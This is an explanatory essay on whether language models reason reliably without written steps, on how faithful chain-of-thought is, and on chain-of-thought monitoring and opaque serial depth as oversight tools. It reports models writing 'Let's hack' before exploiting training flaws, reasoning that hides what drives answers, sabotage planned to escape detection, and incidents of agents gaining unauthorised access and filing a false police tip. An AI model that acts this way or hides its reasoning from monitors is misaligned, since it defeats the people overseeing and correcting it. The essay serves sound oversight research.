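Writing out steps divides a problem into smaller pieces, but the model still has to solve each piece by implicit reasoning. Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025), in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, show what happens when one piece remains too hard. They trained 12-layer transformers on single facts about 1,000 entities, but on multi-step questions about only 900 of them, and tested the models on the other 100.

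| Accuracy on held-out entities | With CoT | Without CoT |
|---|---|---|
| Which of three entities has the highest or lowest value? | 96% | 91% |
| Sort three entities by value | 92% | 18% |
| Follow two links in a row | 100% | 0% |
| Find the one entity that meets two conditions | 1% | 0% |

Chain of thought (CoT) makes the greatest difference when one lookup needs the result of another. It hardly helps with the last task, which requires finding the entity that appears on two lists, although both models answered all of those questions correctly for familiar entities. With CoT, the model wrote the correct lists of candidates for 93% of the held-out questions, then failed to find the entity they shared. It still had to do that final step without written reasoning, and it hadn't learned to do so for new entities.

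Pengmei and colleagues also found a stage in training at which models often gave the right answer after wrong or missing steps. This gap between answers and steps closed with more training, but it was wider for harder tasks. During that stage, the models evidently reached the answer by a route that bypassed the written steps, which is what people suspect of models that answer at once.

Large pretrained models have trouble with long written chains too. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, gave four open models tasks such as tracking an odd-or-even state through 10 to 50 actions. Accuracy fell as the chains grew, and the errors were spread very unevenly. On the 50-action version, 78.6% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors came from recalling the wrong name. The assumption that every step is equally reliable therefore fails for written reasoning as well, and there is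 no sign that the model has stopped working step by step.

The model often still contained the right method when it made these errors. On a sample of them, switching off one of several attention heads raised the average probability of the right token by about 0.6. Li and colleagues built a system that chooses which heads to switch off as the model generates text. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy over seven tasks from 41.7% to 48.5%, or to 61.3% when they supplied the locations of the errors. A failure can therefore mean that a worse procedure overrode a sound one in the same network.

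Qwen3-8B, a newer model of similar size, averaged 80.5% without any correction. It solved 98.7% of the odd-or-even problems but only 24.7% of the many-digit multiplications. Li and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks explains much of the improvement. They describe the long problems as going beyond the training data, but nobody outside the companies knows how long the chains in that data were.

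Models therefore fail on unfamiliar problems both with and without CoT. They fail more often without it, and the gap is very large on problems that require a chain of dependent steps. Without CoT, the model has to get every step right in a single pass, and the researcher has no written steps to check.

### A stronger test

A more informative experiment would compare matched conditions with and without written reasoning, test changes of pattern that the researchers chose in advance, and intervene on an intermediate value. Chained arithmetic would be a good task for it.

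Researchers would train one model on problems with only the final answers and an identical one on the same problems with the steps written out. A third, trained with meaningless tokens in place of the steps, would show how much extra computation helps by itself. Each number of subtracted variables would appear equally often in training, so that rarity couldn't explain a failure. The researchers would leave certain arrangements out of the training data, such as subtracted variables in both the second and fourth steps. The test problems would come in pairs that differ only in whether a step reads b = a − 3 or b = 3 − a.

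Before running the test, the researchers would write down the answer that each method predicts. Take this problem, modulo 23:

a = 6 + 2, b = 3 − a, c = 4 + b, c = ?

The right answer is 22, and the two versions of chaining give 9 and 15. A model that keeps answering 9 is chaining numbers, while one whose wrong answers are scattered is more likely to be attempting the calculation and making mistakes. An accuracy score can't distinguish these cases because it counts all wrong answers the same way.

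The intervention needs a second problem in which b has a different value and the last step is different too:

a = 7 + 5, b = 22 − a, c = 9 + b, c = ?

In this problem, b is 10 and the answer is 19. The researchers would copy the state that seems to hold b from this problem into the first one. If the model uses b, it should then answer 4 + 10 = 14, which is correct for neither problem. An answer of 19 would mean that the patch had carried over the finished result, while an unchanged answer of 22 would mean that the model didn't rely on that state. In the CoT model, the researchers would change the written value of b to 10 and check whether the model also answers 14.

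Researchers would also have to choose the layer and position to patch using one set of problems, then test that choice on another. Otherwise they could try hundreds of combinations and report whichever happened to work. Selecting results this way probably inflated the success rates for back-patching.

Of the experiments so far, Cheng and Zhang's work on graph search comes closest to answering the question, because it combined matched training conditions with an intervention. But they didn't identify the surface pattern they tested until after the models had failed on longer paths, so the pattern may explain those failures better than it predicts new ones.

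Outside researchers could run the matched pairs on Astra today, with and without written reasoning. Only OpenAI could do the patching.

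## Relying on answers that come without reasons

Most people who use a model see a test score and an answer to their own question, but never run a controlled experiment on the model. Suppose a model answers 87.5% of a company's test questions correctly without written reasoning, and an employee then asks it something new. The chance that this answer is right is 87.5% only if the new question resembles one drawn at random from the test.

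### What an average hides

Imagine that nine in ten of the test problems are of a familiar kind, and the model gets 95% of them right. In the remaining tenth the familiar pattern breaks, and the model gets 20% right. Its overall score is

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.875

A second model that gets 87.5% of each kind right has the same score, but it is more than four times as likely as the first model to be right on an unfamiliar problem.

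The first model's accuracy also depends on who uses it. If a share *w* of someone's problems is unfamiliar, its accuracy for that person is 0.95 − 0.75*w*, or 57.5% when half the problems are unfamiliar. This is a realistic worry, because people often turn to a model for problems they don't already know how to solve.

An increase in the overall score can also mislead. If the developer raised accuracy on familiar problems from 95% to 100%, the total would rise to 92% with no change in accuracy on the others.

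Separate scores for each kind of problem would show the weakness, but only if the tester knows which kinds to separate. The researchers who studied chained arithmetic knew that subtracting a variable mattered. A user usually doesn't know which kinds matter, and a rare kind may be missing from the test. If a kind makes up 1% of problems, a random test of 300 has about a 5% chance of containing none of them (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), and even a perfect score would then be no evidence that the model can solve them.

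### Whether written reasons explain the answer

One remedy is to ask the model to write out its reasoning. A reader can check the written steps, and the extra serial computation makes the model more accurate on long problems, though not always on unfamiliar ones. But the model may not have used those steps to reach its answer. Claude, for example, described carrying the 1 when it had worked out the sum another way.

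Claude gave that explanation after its answer. A CoT comes first, so it can influence the answer, but the order alone doesn't show that it did. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) calls reasoning "post-hoc" if the model generates it after its conclusion is settled. To detect this, the researchers cut off the CoT after each sentence and checked what the model would answer at that point. If the answer stops changing halfway through, the rest of the CoT probably didn't contribute to it. Post-hoc steps can still describe the model's method correctly, and steps that influence the answer can leave out part of that method.

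#### Questions asked in both directions

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for mismatches between reasons and answers on ordinary questions. They generated 4,834 pairs of questions in which exactly one answer should be yes, such as whether film X came out later than film Y and whether Y came out later than X. They had 15 frontier models reason step by step and collected ten responses to each question.

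Random mistakes could also produce contradictions, so the researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two versions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. Its answers to that whole type of question had to lean towards yes or towards no by at least 5%. And the lean had to favour the wrong answer on the version where the model did worse. These were some of the highest and lowest rates:

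| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 0.04% |

The three models with the lowest rates all reason at length before they answer.

In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to compare a river in India with a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, it correctly answered no in 198 of 200 responses, once with the reason that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. It also answered no in 126 of 200 responses when asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, which is wrong. One of these responses gave the reason that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Either reason could seem plausible on its own, and someone who repeated the second question many times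 and took the majority answer would have been wrong.

More often, the models changed their facts, for instance by giving the same film two different release dates. For the median model, 52% of the unfaithful pairs changed the facts but not the argument. The reasoning in these cases could still be faithful, since a reversed question might lead a model to recall a different date and base its answer on it. That doesn't explain the 18% of pairs in which the model used the same facts but switched arguments. Probes also found partial signs of the lean towards yes or no before the reasoning began.

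The very low rates are hard to interpret. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of their data is still ambiguous after several rounds of filtering, which is more than the rate for any of the three best models in the table. Some of the few pairs counted against those models may therefore come from ambiguous questions. But a model that reaches its answers by an unstated but consistent method would pass this test every time. The researchers accept that consistency is necessary for faithful reasoning but doesn't prove it.

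#### Right answers with missing proofs

In a second experiment, they took 215 problems from the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for undergraduates, and examined solutions from six models that had reached the right final answer. One problem asks for which positive whole numbers *n* the equation

2*a*ⁿ + 3*b*ⁿ = 4*c*ⁿ

has a solution in positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, found that *n* = 1 works. It then tried a single set of values for *n* = 2, which failed, and announced that "careful examination" had ruled out every larger *n*. The answer, *n* = 1, is right, but nothing in the text establishes it. In a separate conversation, the same model recognised the step as invalid.

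Models also took such steps on problems from the 2024 exam, which took place after their training data ended, so memory of published solutions can't be the only cause. When models tried the affected problems again, 65% of the new solutions contained an unjustified jump of this kind, compared with a baseline of 18.8%, so the gaps weren't random slips.

Anyone who read Claude's proof carefully would have noticed the gap. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is more useful for discounting bad answers than for certifying good ones. That is right for most written reasoning, which contains claims the reader hasn't checked. But if every step of a proof is valid, the conclusion holds however the model found it. Faithfulness matters more for predicting how the model will do next time, because a model that guessed and then wrote a good proof may guess wrong on another problem.

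#### Patching the written steps

*Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) tests more directly whether an answer depends on the chain of thought (CoT). It uses activation patching, and its CoT Mediation Index compares the damage from patching hidden states at the CoT tokens with the damage from matched control patches. If patching the CoT tokens lowered a model's accuracy by 30 points and the control patches lowered it by 28, nearly all of the loss would come from disturbing the network at all rather than from losing the written steps.

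The experiments covered three model families, Phi, Qwen and DialoGPT. The CoT's influence was mostly confined to a narrow band of layers. In some cases the index was close to zero even though the text looked plausible. Models tuned for reasoning generally depended on their CoT more than larger models without that tuning. This fits the low rates of contradiction that Arcuschin and colleagues found in reasoning models.

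An index near zero means that a reader can't tell from the text alone whether the model relied on its written steps. The steps may still be correct, since a model that can solve an easy problem in one pass may also write out a correct route to the answer without using it.

### Plans that need written text

If models can do only shallow reasoning without writing, their unexplained answers are less reliable, but their more elaborate plans should be visible in their written reasoning. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, a group of about 40 researchers from AI companies, universities and other institutions, make this argument in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). They recommend chain-of-thought monitoring, in which an automated system reads a model's reasoning and flags anything suspicious.

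Their argument starts from the claim that the most severe harms, such as sabotage that has to escape detection, probably require a lot of planning. To plan, a model has to store intermediate results and build on them. One forward pass allows only a limited number of steps, so a long enough plan must go through the chain of thought. People can by default understand the chain of thought, because models first learn to write from human text.

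Korbak and colleagues distinguish a model's need to reason in text from its tendency to do so. A model may write out its intentions even on a task it could do without written reasoning, and models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their training. Monitoring can catch such cases, but when a task doesn't require written reasoning, a harmless-looking chain of thought is weak evidence of safety.

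The first premise is the weakest part of the argument because, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledge, some dangerous actions require little reasoning. For example, an agent can delete the wrong files without a long plan. Korbak and colleagues also warn that a chain of thought can omit relevant reasoning, and that further training could make it harder to read.

#### Counting the hidden steps

In March 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues made the argument about serial steps precise using opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of simple operations between readable tokens. Multiplying many pairs of numbers at once adds one operation to the chain, but adding four numbers together adds two, because the numbers are first added in pairs and then the two sums are added.

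They illustrate the count with a tiny network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The first hidden layer multiplies and then applies a simple function, which makes 2 operations in a row. The second multiplies, adds in two rounds and applies the function, which makes 4. The output multiplies and adds in two rounds, which makes 3, so the total depth is 9.

For Google's Gemma 3 models, the same kind of calculation gives these upper bounds, where *T* is the number of tokens:

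| Model | Upper bound on depth | At the maximum input length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ *T* | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ *T* | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ *T* | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ *T* | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Doubling the length of its input adds 20 operations. But if the 27B model were redesigned to feed its hidden state back 100 times before writing anything readable, the bound would be over a million.

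An upper bound is useful here because it limits how much serial work a model can hide, but it doesn't show how much of that depth the model uses, or how well. Nobody knows how many elementary operations a harmful plan requires, so neither 4,490 nor 11,662 is a known safe level. The measure also depends on a judgement about what counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat ordinary tokens as readable because models learn them from human writing, but note that heavy training for other goals would weaken this argument.

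### When models need less text

If implicit reasoning does generalise, a good test score is better evidence that the model's next answer will be right, but a monitor can see less of how the model reached it. A model with hidden reasoning can still give unreliable answers. GPT-6 Astra, for example, solves some kinds of problem almost perfectly without CoT and does badly on others.

In an April post for OpenAI, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) described CoT monitoring as an important part of the company's safety strategy. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by OpenAI researchers, found that it works better than monitoring actions alone, and that longer CoTs are typically easier to monitor. By November, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI were predicting that CoT monitoring would become harder as models become more intelligent. As warning signs, they tracked how well a model reasons without CoT and how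 well it can control what its CoT contains. Better pretraining improves reasoning without CoT, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its CoT.

OpenAI already reports, in documentation quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour than those of earlier models. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) reports that Pachocki has warned against a race into unmonitorability. In 2025, Pachocki, Korbak and other researchers asked developers to test for monitorability and publish the results. Constantin reports that such results go to the European AI Office under the EU's code of practice.

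The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has become more worried about AI oversight during 2026. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* summarises a report based on 25 expert interviews. The report found that existing oversight methods largely worked but depended on features of current models that were likely to erode. The experts disagreed about whether models that reason in hidden states would replace those that reason in writing. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the features oversight depends on were weakening in AISI's tests of unreleased models, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

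Redwood Research wants companies to disclose the opaque serial depth of their models. It calculates that no CoT model with public weights exceeds 17,000, and it would be surprised if a closed model exceeded twice that. Looping the layers to double a model's depth would add as much serial depth as years of ordinary growth, and continuous thoughts could add far more. A company can calculate the figure before training, while it can still choose another design. Redwood considers the cause of Astra's lower monitorability unclear, but thinks the public evidence is consistent with a deeper architecture being a significant part of the cause.

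A limit on depth would not be enough by itself if OpenAI is right about pretraining. A better-trained model can do more within the same number of layers, so it could stop writing out its reasoning even if its depth stayed constant. Redwood implicitly accepts this, since it recommends using the measure alongside tests of reasoning without CoT.

### Finding out what went wrong

In *Suspicious Minds*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI which people can't monitor undermines accountability, and that gains in capability shouldn't make AI harder to scrutinise. They begin with incidents from 2026 in which OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's agents submitted a false tip to a police department.

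After an incident of this sort, investigators can usually reconstruct what the system did, but it is much harder to establish why. The agent might have misread its instructions, followed a misleading cue or carried out a plan, and each needs a different fix. A CoT can help investigators tell these apart, though the contradictory answers about rivers and films are a reason not to assume that it gives the agent's real reasons. If the agent wrote no reasoning, investigators have to work backwards from its actions, or rerun it under changed conditions to see what changes its behaviour.

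Some questions of responsibility don't depend on the model's reasons. If a lender used the model that scores 87.5% to assess unusual loan applications, and had never tested it on those separately, the lender would have little basis for blaming the model, whatever the model had written. The important evidence would be a record of which problems the lender tested and who decided that the results were good enough.

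### Checks that don't rely on the model's reasons

Monitoring can also catch ordinary errors. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability to include whether a system is functioning as intended, and lists mistakes among the things overseers need to detect. Users can do some of this monitoring themselves, even when an answer comes with no explanation.

One check is to vary the form of the question. Rewording alone is a weak check, because a model can still use the same shortcut on the reworded question. For example, GPT-4o had much the same trouble with subtracted variables when the equations were rewritten as sentences about apples. A better check changes something a shortcut might depend on, such as the order of the statements or a famous name, without changing what determines the answer. Another is to make a change that *should* alter the answer. If the model gives the same answer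 after b = a − 3 is replaced with b = 3 − a, when the answers should differ, it isn't doing the calculation.

Yes-or-no questions about whether one thing is larger, later or further south than another are easy to reverse. If a model gives the same answer both ways round, one answer must be wrong. This check always catches a model that answers no to everything, but it catches one that guesses at random only half the time. It never catches a model that consistently uses a wrong date.

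Another check is to compare the immediate answer with a worked one. The worked answer should come from a separate conversation, so that the model isn't simply defending what it has already said. How much their agreement is worth depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Take an unfamiliar problem on which the immediate answer has a 20% chance of being right and the worked answer an 80% chance, and suppose the two chances are independent. Both are right 16% of the time, and both are wrong 16% of the time. If two wrong answers coincide only once in 20 times, then

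P(right, given agreement) = 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.008) ≈ 95%

If the same misleading cue always produces the same wrong answer, the figure is 0.16 / 0.32, or 50%. Agreement is therefore good evidence that an answer is right only when the mistakes are unlikely to match. Disagreement is useful either way, because at least one answer must be wrong and the user has reason to look more closely.

The strongest check is to verify the result without the model, which is often much easier than solving the problem. A user can check a completed Sudoku in a minute or two, substitute a solution back into an equation, or run a program on cases with known results. For a question that chains facts together, a user can look up each fact in turn, starting with the bridge entity. If the model names the host of the Olympics in the year of someone's birth, the user can look up the birth year and then that year's host.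 This works whether or not the model ever represented the year.

Other answers, such as a medical judgement or a forecast, are hard to verify, so a user has to rely on the model's record with similar cases. An organisation can build that record by checking a sample of answers, as long as the sample isn't purely random. In the example with the average of 87.5%, a random sample of 100 answers would include only about ten to unfamiliar problems. Deliberately picking 20 unfamiliar problems would expose the weakness, because the model would get about 4 right instead of the 19 expected from its record on familiar problems.
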